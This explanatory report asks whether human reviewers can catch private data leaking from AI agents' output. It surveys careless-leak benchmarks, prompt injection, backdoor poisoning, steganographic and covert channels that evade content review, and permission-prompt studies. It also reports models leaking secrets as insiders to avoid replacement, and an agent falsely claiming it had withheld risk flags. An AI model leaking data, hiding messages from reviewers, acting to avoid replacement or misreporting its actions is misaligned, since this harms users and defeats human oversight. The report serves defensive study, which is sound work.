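# Can Human Reviewers Detect Data Hidden in an AI Agent's Ordinary-Looking Output?

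## What does it mean for data to leave inside ordinary-looking output?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that can take actions as well as answer questions. It may send messages, edit files, run code or call online services. Outbound content is everything the agent sends beyond the system that runs it, including emails, reports, program code and requests to websites. Some of that content may contain private data that should not have been sent. Security specialists call this exfiltration when someone arranges it on purpose or manipulates the agent into it. A careless leak happens when the agent includes private data by mistake during a routine task. An obvious safeguard against both is content review, in which a person or a program reads the outbound content and decides whether it may be sent. How well this works depends on whether the reviewer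 can notice the private data.

Suppose a small consulting firm's AI assistant has access to the shared folders and writes a quarterly report for an outside client. A partner reads the report before sending it. The folders hold what the report needs, but also the fee that another client pays, notes on a colleague's sick leave and a password that someone once pasted into a memo. The partner knows what a good report looks like, but she has not read all the folders, so she often cannot tell whether a sentence draws on the right file or the wrong one.

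### Four ways a leak comes about

An agent may leak data simply by being careless. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated office. A recruiter asks an agent to send an update on a job candidate, using material from email and shared documents. The agent finds the candidate's background check and includes it in the message to the hiring manager, who should not see it. The researchers tested 12 agents on 936 tasks of this sort, and the share of tasks with at least one such disclosure ranged from 32.5% for the best agent to 94.4% for the worst. Because the researchers wrote the instructions to make oversharing tempting and kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked data, these rates are not estimates of what happens in real offices.

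The kind of data that leaks matters to a reviewer. On average, the agents leaked 84.7% of the personal preferences they should have protected and 76.5% of the booking details, but only 29.4% of the US social security numbers and 17.1% of the credit-card information. A card number is recognizable as a secret in any text, but personal preferences, which the agents leaked most, look like ordinary prose. One run without a leak also doesn't prove much, because when Guo and colleagues repeated each task five times, the share of tasks that leaked at least once rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

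Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found much the same with 15 agents and 117 everyday requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also includes personal items. Nobody attacked the agents, yet 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half of the scenarios. The scenarios came from a search for situations that provoke leaks, so the researchers use the rates to rank agents, not to predict behaviour in deployment. Being good at the task did not prevent leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. Both research teams judge leaks by "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the setting it came from. The same calendar entry may be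 fine to share with a spouse but not with a manager. A reviewer therefore has to know who the recipient is and what that person may see, as well as what the text contains.

A leak can also start with an outsider. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a candidate who hides text in a CV telling a recruitment system that scores CVs to approve it. The attack is possible because a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates the operator's instructions from the material they apply to. Developers can make the attack harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that they will never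 rule it out.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three conditions that together let an attacker use it to steal data: the agent has access to private data, it takes in content that an attacker could have written, and it can communicate with the outside. An agent that reads hostile web pages but holds no private data has nothing worth stealing, and an agent that holds private data but cannot communicate with the outside has no way to send it out. When all three conditions are met, an attacker can tell the agent what to fetch and where to send it. The consulting firm's assistant meets them all once it reads email from strangers, and most useful assistants will meet them too. By mid-2025, researchers had reported attacks of this type on well over a dozen commercial products.

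Defences have improved since. In August, Willison (2026) reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from an outside firm. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's recent Claude models in the company's coding tool, running in a mode where software vets the agent's actions. Willison welcomed the result and asked for more independent confirmation. He has more faith in removing one of the three conditions, usually outside communication.

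Someone may also have tampered with the model before the firm installed it. In data poisoning, an attacker publishes text online in the hope that a developer will collect it as training data. The aim may be to create a backdoor, a phrase that makes the finished model misbehave when it appears. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the exfiltration of sensitive data among the possible results. AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports on a joint study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, in which about 250 documents were enough to poison models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would be a great deal of text for a large model.

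Attackers can also alter a finished model and upload it to the public sites where developers share models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that such a model can pass normal functional testing because the bad behaviour may appear only under rare conditions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that in an agent, the trigger might be a particular prompt or stage of a task, and the effect might be an action, not just a sentence. The partner could therefore read a year of reports with nothing wrong in them and learn little about the next one.

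Finally, the model itself may act against the organisation that runs it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from June 2025, describes simulations in which 16 leading models handled email for fictional companies. In one, a competitor asked for a military contractor's confidential blueprints. Across the scenarios, models from every developer at least sometimes behaved like a malicious insider when that was the only way to achieve their goals or avoid replacement, and some leaked secrets. The researchers had deliberately removed the honest options, which they found models generally preferred when available. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

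### Five kinds of leak, sorted by what a reader could see

The cause of a leak doesn't determine how visible it is. Suppose the fee that the firm's other client pays is private. It could leave in the quarterly report in any of five ways.

1. Stated openly but buried. The fee stands in plain words on page 31, in a note under a table. A reader who gets that far, and knows whose fee it is, can catch it.
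2. Paraphrased or inferable. The report never gives the figure, but it mentions that a similar manufacturer nearby pays a third less, and the client can work out the rest.
3. Present in the file but not displayed. The document contains data that the normal view leaves out, such as remnants of an earlier draft. Someone who inspects the file can find it; someone who reads the page cannot.
4. Carried only by wording. Where several phrasings would be equally natural, the choice among them can mean something to a recipient who knows how to interpret it. Every sentence is still true, relevant and fluent.
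5. Carried outside the content. The information lies in when the report goes out, or how large it is. The text has nothing in it to find.

Software that searches for known words works best on open statements and can miss paraphrases, so Goel and Gurevych scored their agents with both a text-matching program and a language model that looked for rewordings. The two methods agreed on 97.7% of verdicts about leaks, which suggests that careless agents mostly copy what they should not share and seldom disguise it. But both methods relied on a list of items that must not appear, which the partner at the consulting firm doesn't have and nobody could easily write for her.

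Intentional leaks, whether in data that a file does not display or in its wording, are forms of steganography, which means hiding the existence of a message inside something innocent. Encryption hides a message's content but not its existence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction similar to the one between undisplayed data and wording, dividing text methods into those that use format, such as spacing and layout, and those that use the language itself. The boundary between displayed and undisplayed data is a little rough. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* repeats a story that Margaret Thatcher, angry about leaked cabinet papers, had word processors mark each document through the spacing between words so that she could trace disloyal ministers. The spaces were visible, but finding the mark requires measuring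 the document rather than reading it, so it fits best with undisplayed data. Some methods of hiding a message in wording have mathematical proofs of security, which limit what any reader could detect.

Timing and size can both serve as covert channels, which are ways of passing information that nobody designed for communication and that the rules do not allow. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, explain that a timing channel conveys information through when something happens rather than what happens.

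A careless agent may leak data by stating it openly, paraphrasing it or occasionally leaving it in a file. It has no reason to encode data in its choice of synonyms, and no partner to decode it. Leaks through wording or timing require an arrangement between a sender and a receiver, so they point to an attacker, a tampered model or a model working against its operator. Those three can also use the plain methods, and they have little need to hide the data better where nobody reads the output closely.

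### Lampson's program and Simmons's prisoners

Computer scientists encountered this problem long before language models existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on his own confidential data. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence for a complaint, but if it passes his data to its owner, there will generally be no sign of it. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

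Lampson listed several ways a program could leak a customer's data to the program's owner. It could keep the data until the owner next called it, write the data to a file the owner can open, or send the owner a message. More subtly, it could hide the data in its bill, which the customer cannot block because the owner has to receive it. Lampson estimated that a strict bill format would limit the hidden information to somewhere between a few bits and some tens of bits, but eliminating it would take much more drastic measures. He called outputs like the bill legitimate channels and distinguished them from storage that others can read and from covert channels, such as the program's effect on the speed of the machine. (Later writers use "covert channel" more broadly and include storage.) An agent's report to a client is a legitimate channel in the same sense, but it has thousands of words instead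 of a few figures.

Cutting the program off from all others would solve the problem, but Lampson thought this impractical. He proposed that the customer determine what goes into the bill, rather than read it more carefully. This is much like a buyer filling in a purchase order from published prices, where the seller may only accept or refuse the order.

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, introduced a reader who inspects the messages in his 1983 prisoners' problem. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and passes only those that look innocent. He allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forged one and fool one of the prisoners. They accept his terms on the condition that they can authenticate what they receive, and they look for a way to hide a second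 message inside the letters he approves.

The puzzle came from arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union check how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet side needed digital signatures that the Americans could not forge. Simmons discovered that the signatures could carry extra information, which in this case might have been the missiles' locations.

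In content review, a person or a program takes the warden's place. Anderson follows standard practice in cryptography and assumes that the warden knows the general method and lacks only the secret key the prisoners share. He also distinguishes wardens who only pass or stop a letter from those who change it. Postal censors in the Second World War changed messages. One altered a telegram from "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply asked whether father was dead or deceased.

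### How to score a reviewer

Three numbers describe how a reviewer performs. The hit rate is the share of real leaks that the reviewer catches, the miss rate is the share that the reviewer doesn't catch, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly flags. A fourth number, the base rate, is the share of all items under review that contain a leak, which doesn't depend on the reviewer.

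Experiments often use a base rate of one half and report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In that design, guessing scores 50% on average. A reviewer who sees no difference between clean and leaking reports and flags a fraction p of them at random will be right about a fraction p of the leaking reports and 1 − p of the clean ones, which averages to one half for any p. Flagging everything, flagging nothing and tossing a coin therefore all have an expected score of 50%. In a small test, a reviewer can also score well by luck. Someone who guesses on 20 reports will get 14 or more right about once in 17 tries.

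Leaks are presumably much rarer outside the laboratory, which makes accuracy a poor measure of a reviewer's skill. If one report in 100 leaks, a reviewer who approves every report is 99% accurate but catches no leaks. Flags are also less likely to be correct when leaks are rare. The University of Texas' *Intrusion Detection* lecture gives the example of software that watches a network for attacks. Attacks make up 1% of the traffic, and the software correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of harmless traffic. Out of 10,000 connections, it catches 90 of the 100 attacks but also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless connections, so about 92% of its alarms are false. A reviewer who catches 60% of leaks and wrongly flags 40% of harmless reports would be 60% accurate in an experiment where half the reports leak, but if only 1% leaked, just 1.5% of her flags would be correct.

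With base rate b, hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, the share of flags that are correct is bh / (bh + (1 − b)f). When b is small, most flags are false unless f is also very small. Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate limits a detector of rare events more than the hit rate does. If one report in 1,000 leaks data and the reviewer catches 90% of leaks, most of her flags will be wrong unless she flags fewer than one clean report in 1,000.

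A hit rate can also mislead when the sender can try again. Vendors of protective software often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which Willison calls a failing grade in security. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

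## What leaks have been found in agents' output, and who found them?

Few of the public cases from 2025 and 2026 are known thefts. In most cases, someone found private data in a public place and could not tell whether anyone else had already taken it. In others, researchers attacked a product to show that it would leak.

The clearest theft happened at Together AI, which runs AI models for other businesses. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, describes the company's disclosure of 21 November. An AI coding agent working on one of Together AI's public code projects saved a credential (a password or digital key) in the code. The credential gave access to a private store of prompts that customers had sent to three models, mostly on four days in June and July. An intruder downloaded the prompts before the company undid the change. The credential was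 visible in the code, so a person who read the change before it went public could have caught it, as could a program that searches code for credentials.

The stolen prompts included five fake credentials that security researchers had planted. These decoys have no legitimate use, so when somebody tries one, the researchers know that the data has escaped. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Dragos, an industrial security company, sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and fake credentials to popular AI services between July and November, and that outsiders opened the links and used the credentials. Dragos was testing what happens to data that goes into AI services, not what agents send out, but the method would work for both. A decoy can reveal a leak that no reader could see, provided the thief tries to use it.

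### Private data in public places

In September 2026 the security company Glow reported a much larger exposure in *PixelLeak*, which describes more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had published on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI company. Typically, a developer had asked an agent to change how a program looked and to show colleagues the screen before and after. GitHub lets people attach pictures through a web browser, but the agents worked through typed commands and could not use that feature. Some put the pictures in a public repository (a project folder on GitHub) instead.

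At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the leaked screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. Markovic (2026) explains in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the security team missed them because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and published outside the company's GitHub account. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the company. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories employees had created under their own usernames, so a company that searched only its own account would have found very little. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the workaround as a standard procedure within a week. Between them, these agents put more than 1,000 images and screen recordings online, and some revealed features that the vendor had not yet released.

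These pictures were made for colleagues reviewing the work, who were entitled to see the screens and were looking for mistakes in the layout. They could not have learned from a picture that strangers could open it too, because the problem was where the agent had put the file. Glow also warns against relying on programs that scan for secrets, since they read text and not images. Glow sells security products and benefits if the problem looks large, but it reproduced the behaviour in its own laboratory, using Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, on a toy version of Minesweeper.

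Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar near miss inside the company. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check on the agent's actions blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. The check now also looks up whether a destination is public, private or trusted before the agent sends code there. The colleagues looking at the screenshots didn't have this information. Anthropic picked this example for an announcement promoting the feature, so it shows that such a check can work but not how often it does.

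Agents also leave secrets in files that people seldom open. When a user approves a command in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the tool saves the command in a settings file, along with any password in the command. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials exposed this way in 1,994 public repositories.

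A security professional writing for ironPeak discovered the same problem by chance. The writer had been approving commands after glancing at them for half a second, a habit that Anthropic has also measured in a controlled study, and noticed only afterwards that the settings file had gone into a repository with database passwords and other keys inside. The file was readable all along, but no one had meant to check it.

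In November 2026, researchers found 35,578 apps built with Grok, Elon Musk's AI system, that anyone could open without signing in. The Hacker News' *Over 35,000 Grok-Built Apps Exposed Online, Some Leaking Confidential Data and Passwords* (2026) reports that the apps exposed internal data from 32 organisations, including the social network X. Here too, the content could be suitable for the app's intended users, so a reviewer would have had to try opening the app without signing in to find the leak.

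In another case from that month, the agent itself reported the leak. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a configuration file during a routine code review and collected the computer's settings in bulk, including live passwords. Over 10 sessions it exposed passwords for working systems and access tokens for human-resources data. A password in a list of settings is easy to recognise, but only if someone reads the list.

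### Attacks that researchers staged

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published details of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email and documents. A stranger's email could make Copilot send out internal data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, got Grok to send out a user's chats and other personal information. A similar attack in the same week extracted a password from Copilot. Grok was still leaking data in August, although its developer had known of the flaw since June.

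All three attacks relied on Willison's three conditions. In the Grok attack, the data left in a web request, which users do not normally see. Reading Grok's answer carefully would therefore have given little protection, though software that inspected outgoing requests might have caught the leak. These attacks prove that a theft was possible, but not that a criminal carried one out.

### Twelve routine tasks in Singapore and Korea

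Experiments can show how often agents leak, at least for the tasks they include, but incidents cannot, because nobody counts the harmless outputs. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes. Each institute designed six tasks, and both ran all 12 on systems they had built separately. The tasks included welcoming new employees, handling refunds, booking a flight and writing help pages for the public. Nobody attacked the agents, although one simulated customer was pushy.

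The institutes tested three large models, which they do not name. Each model attempted each task 10 times at each institute, for a total of 720 runs. A fourth model played the user and graded the results. The agents had access to email, databases, calendars and other tools containing plenty of data the tasks did not require, as they would in an ordinary office.

Baek and colleagues sort the risks into five categories:

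- Data awareness: the agent fails to recognise or protect data that is sensitive in any setting, such as a password.
- Audience awareness: the agent gives information to the wrong person or posts it in the wrong place.
- Policy compliance: the agent breaks an explicit rule about how to handle data.
- Data minimization: the agent retrieves, keeps or passes on more than the task needs.
- Access-boundary awareness: the agent opens systems or records that have nothing to do with the task.

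Content review can catch only some of these failures. If an agent searches every customer's file to answer one customer's question, the answer may show no sign of it. To find the problem, a reviewer needs a record of which files the agent opened.

For each task, the researchers wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some about whether the agent did the job and some about whether it protected the data. In one task, the agent had to arrange a meeting with another company and send everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes showed that the agent's company might sue the other company for breach of contract. The agent was supposed to remind its own side about the possible lawsuit without hinting at it to the other side.

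The share of runs that met every criterion ranged from 15.0% to 58.3%, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. The agents did much better on individual criteria, meeting between 80% and 100% of those about safety. Fewer runs met every criterion because each run had several chances to fail. In Singapore's runs of the Korean tasks, for example, one model met 86.9% of the safety criteria, with about six criteria per run. If the failures were independent, it would meet all six in about 43% of runs (0.869⁶). It actually did so in 46.4%.

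Agents could do the job well and still fail on safety. In a customer-service task, a pushy customer demanded the names and prices of the company's suppliers, which the agent was not allowed to reveal. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every criterion for doing the job but broke at least one safety criterion every time, while the third broke none. In Korea's runs of a task about reporting software flaws, all three models met at least 97% of the criteria for doing the job, but only 10% of the runs were fully safe. In a task that involved copying configuration files from a private code project to a public one, between 0% and 10% of the runs were fully safe.

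Baek and colleagues read the runs and conclude that the agents generally recognised obvious secrets such as passwords. Leaks were more common when a user pressed the agent or when the right answer depended on context. For instance, agents put customer information into public help pages, where it didn't belong. This fits what Guo and colleagues found about personal preferences and card numbers.

In one of the tasks about new employees, agents sometimes guessed an email address instead of looking it up. At least eight messages meant for one employee were addressed to the wrong domain, in some cases one that differed from the right domain by only a few characters. Such a message could go to a stranger even if its text was fine for the intended recipient.

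The agents' own reports of whether they had leaked data were unreliable. In a refund task, one agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then listed the flags in its message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. The coding assistant that described its own leak in November may have been accurate, but an agent's assurance that it leaked nothing is weak evidence.

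### Where the human and automated graders disagreed

People at the two institutes checked the automated grader on a tenth of the runs. Each institute's sample had 408 criteria. The checkers disagreed with the grader on 3 criteria in Singapore's sample (99.3% agreement) and 18 in Korea's (95.6%). Each sample included 192 safety criteria, and they disagreed on 1 of these in Singapore's and 9 in Korea's.

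Most of the disputes were about how to interpret a criterion, not about what the agent had done. One agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove any sensitive data. It read only the titles, so it never saw the sensitive data, which was in the text below them. The automated grader marked the agent as safe because nothing had leaked. The human grader said the criterion did not apply because the agent never had any sensitive data to leak. In another run, an agent extracted the wrong data but structured it correctly, and the graders disagreed on whether to give it credit for the structure.

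The dispute over the unread issues affects how to interpret the safety scores. An agent that gives up early has little opportunity to leak, so counting it as safe would reward failure. The researchers therefore excluded safety criteria that an agent never got far enough to be tested on. For one model in Korea's runs, the excluded criteria made up 19.1% of the safety criteria on the Korean tasks.

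High agreement between the graders also doesn't mean that a reviewer in an office would do as well. The automated grader had a full record of the agent's actions and a checklist that often named the exact information to look for, while the partner at the consulting firm has only the finished report. And because the agents met most of the criteria, even a grader that passed everything would have been right most of the time.

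The set-up of the test affected the results more than the choice of grader did. On the six Singapore tasks, the same model met every criterion in 58.3% of runs at one institute and 35.0% at the other, even though the institutes had agreed on the tasks and the scoring. These rates are a poor guide to what any particular company should expect.

### Fifteen agents on 117 everyday requests

Goel and Gurevych tested 15 agents with requests chosen to provoke leaks and found an average leak rate of 67.9%. They also distinguished agents that were careful about what they shared from agents that leaked less because they avoided tasks. GPT-5.4 leaked in 18.8% of all scenarios, but it refused or deflected 41.9% of them and leaked in 32.4% of those it attempted. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 1.7% and leaked in 14.0% of the rest, so its low rate came from choosing what to share. Two OpenAI models released after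 the researchers had built the scenarios leaked in 28.1% and 45.0% of those they attempted.

In the main test, each agent received the contents of the user's apps as text and wrote a single message or calendar entry. The researchers then had two of the more careful agents operate the apps on screen. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced something, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. These samples are small, but nothing in them suggests that operating the apps makes agents more careful.

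In one of these runs, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send Nora a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent sent all 12, including reminders about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. Content review would probably have caught this, because the message was short and the user knew both Nora and the list. In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague. The user could also have caught this by reading the update.

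The automatic scorer agreed closely with human annotators. Two annotators labelled a tenth of the benchmark without seeing the scorer's verdicts, and their agreement with it was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and runs from 0 for chance-level agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. The correction matters here because about two-thirds of the outputs leaked, so a scorer that always answered "leak" would have been right that often. Replacing the scorer's language model with one from another developer left 99.8% of its verdicts on leaks unchanged.

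Goel and Gurevych also tried a reviewer that, unlike the scorer, had no list of what each message must and must not contain. This reviewer was a separate language model that read each draft before it went out and removed whatever it classified as private. It was not given the task. Across three agents, the share of drafts that leaked private information fell from 37.7% to 10.2%. However, the share that contained everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%, because the reviewer also deleted information that belonged in the message.

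Changing the agents' instructions worked better than using a separate reviewer. When the agents had to state, before writing, who the recipient was and what would be appropriate to tell that person, leaks in the scenarios they attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of complete messages rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. The agents had context that the reviewer lacked, but they seem to have needed to be told to use it.

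### Which kinds of leak the cases show

Most of these leaks stated private data openly, but nobody checked in time. They included the credential in Together AI's code, the billing records in the screenshots, the customer details in the help pages and Nora's list. The settings files are closer to data that a file contains but does not display, because a person looking at the finished software would not see them. The data in Grok's web request was also outside the user's normal view. Paraphrased leaks seem to be uncommon, as Goel and Gurevych's scoring suggested.

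None of the cases involved data hidden in the wording, timing or size of a message. In the one confirmed theft from an agent's output, at Together AI, the intruder needed only a key that the agent had left in public.

However, people found these leaks in ways that are more likely to catch data left in readable form. Glow and Apiiro searched public sites for data they could recognise, and the writer at ironPeak happened to notice a readable password. If an agent hid another client's fee in the wording of a quarterly report, the report would look like any other in the recipient's inbox. The record includes only the leaks that someone detected, so the absence of thefts hidden in wording is weak evidence of how many there have been. A decoy might expose one, but only if the recipient acted on the false information in a way that the decoy's owner could see.

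## Do people notice when an agent openly tries to send data out?

Permission prompts are meant to make someone check what an agent is about to do. Before a coding agent runs a command, the software can show the command to the user and wait for them to allow or refuse it. This should be the easiest kind of review, because the reviewer has one short item to read and any warning sign is visible.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a large test of such prompts in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it had no effect, since only the text had changed.

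The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, in which software vets the agent's actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the sampling error in the human figure is about two percentage points either way.

The software blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the software would have allowed, so both caught 137 commands and neither caught 110. Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the software alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the software missed. The numbers are small, but commands that get past software also seem harder for people to catch, so adding a human reviewer may help less than one would expect.

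People caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, and rarity may contribute, since people tend to miss what they seldom see. The drop may also reflect who reached the later prompts, because people who click quickly get through more prompts and may have been less careful from the start.

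Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands about as often, refusing 5% of dangerous commands late in a session would mean that they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

### When people really read

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and these high rates don't prove that people are careless.

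Claude Code can also present a plan and ask the user to approve it, and users reject 39% of these plans. Many of them probably want the work done differently and haven't spotted any danger, so the figure doesn't measure how often users detect a threat. It does show that people who routinely approve commands will still stop and disagree with a plan.

One likely reason is that a plan gives them more to disagree with. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how products ask for approval and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least. Users also have to review commands far more often than plans. Anthropic says developers may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

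Many users respond by turning the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the tool to stop asking about a type of command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how tired or rushed they were.

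Careful checking takes time, and people often misjudge whether they have done it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 programmers worked on a series of tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of these 71 errors. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Yet in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

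The programmers readily saw that something was wrong when the tests failed visibly, and some of that alertness may have carried over. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, and the errors were bugs, not leaks. But a leak also causes no visible failure, since a report that includes another client's fee can still be clear, complete and on time.

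### Is 13.6% too low or too high?

Anthropic published its experiment to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so it had an interest in showing that the software did much better than people. It also chose the commands, which could have made the human figure too low, the software's figure too high, or both. Anthropic's earlier article gives some reason to suspect that the software's figure was too high. In that article, the software missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, compared with 11% of the commands in the experiment, although Anthropic had improved the software in between. Anthropic also warned in the article that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

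The testers were not working on their own projects, which probably lowered their hit rate. A wrong approval had no consequences for them, and they had no passwords or customers of their own to protect. They also knew less than a project's owner would about what the agent should be accessing. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, which would raise the rate.

Anthropic also looked at sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These users had their own projects at stake, but they also chose which mode to use. People may choose differently for risky work, so the comparison can't show that the mode caused the difference.

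The testers' level of skill is also unclear. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its article but as developers in the chart caption that Willison quotes. If many of them seldom worked with typed commands, experienced developers might do better. Willison finds it easy to believe that constant requests for confirmation wear people down, but notes that auto mode still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

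Testers who don't know a study's purpose detect less than people whose job is to look for danger, but their results are more realistic for everyday use, where no one announces an attack. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, also hid their purpose, and they had no product to defend. They asked 303 people to do everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. People reported anything unusual 8.6% of the time when the only warning was a general notice at the start, and 25.0% of the time when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output.

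In one task, an email agent leaked private information in its replies and then deleted the evidence. People noticed something wrong 9.3% of the time with the notice and 15% with the alert. This is a harder test than Anthropic's because the agent never asked for approval. Before the tasks, 75.9% of the participants had said that they often check what an AI system produces, so people's accounts of their own habits are a poor guide to what they will notice.

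The type of danger matters most for content review. Anyone who understood Anthropic's commands could see that they were dangerous, whatever the project, while a reviewer would see the danger in a client's fee in a quarterly report only if they knew whose fee it was. In this respect, 13.6% probably overestimates how often people would catch a leak in ordinary prose.

Some of these biases would raise the measured hit rate and others would lower it, and nobody has measured their size, so the exact figure shouldn't be applied to other settings. The finding that people miss most dangerous commands is more reliable, because the true hit rate would have to be nearly four times the measured rate to reach even 50%.

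### Players who expected threats

People do much better when they know that threats are coming and see many of them. The evidence is informal and comes from a browser game where players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes more than 40,000 plays and about 409,000 decisions. The game warned players to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands.

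The game's author reports a mean accuracy of 66.3% and takes this to mean that the average player missed one threat in three. If accuracy here covers all decisions, the average player did no better than someone who approved every command, who would have been right about 66% of the time. The miss rates for each type of threat are easier to interpret. Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that went beyond the task, for instance by opening a file of credentials.

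So even alert players overlooked threats to data about three times as often as plain destruction. Anthropic's article doesn't break down its results this way. If its testers followed the same pattern, they caught fewer than 13.6% of the commands that would have leaked data.

Players most often missed a command with a familiar, harmless-sounding name, approving it 64.7% of the time. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed what the command would really do, which included sending data to an outside address. The miss rate was 52.5% for the three commands whose effects were visible in the log but not in the command itself, compared with 28.4% for the other commands that sent data out or ran untrusted code.

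About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players often refused harmless commands that looked alarming, including one that they blocked 59% of the time. At work, such refusals would slow the agent down and give people a reason to switch the prompts off.

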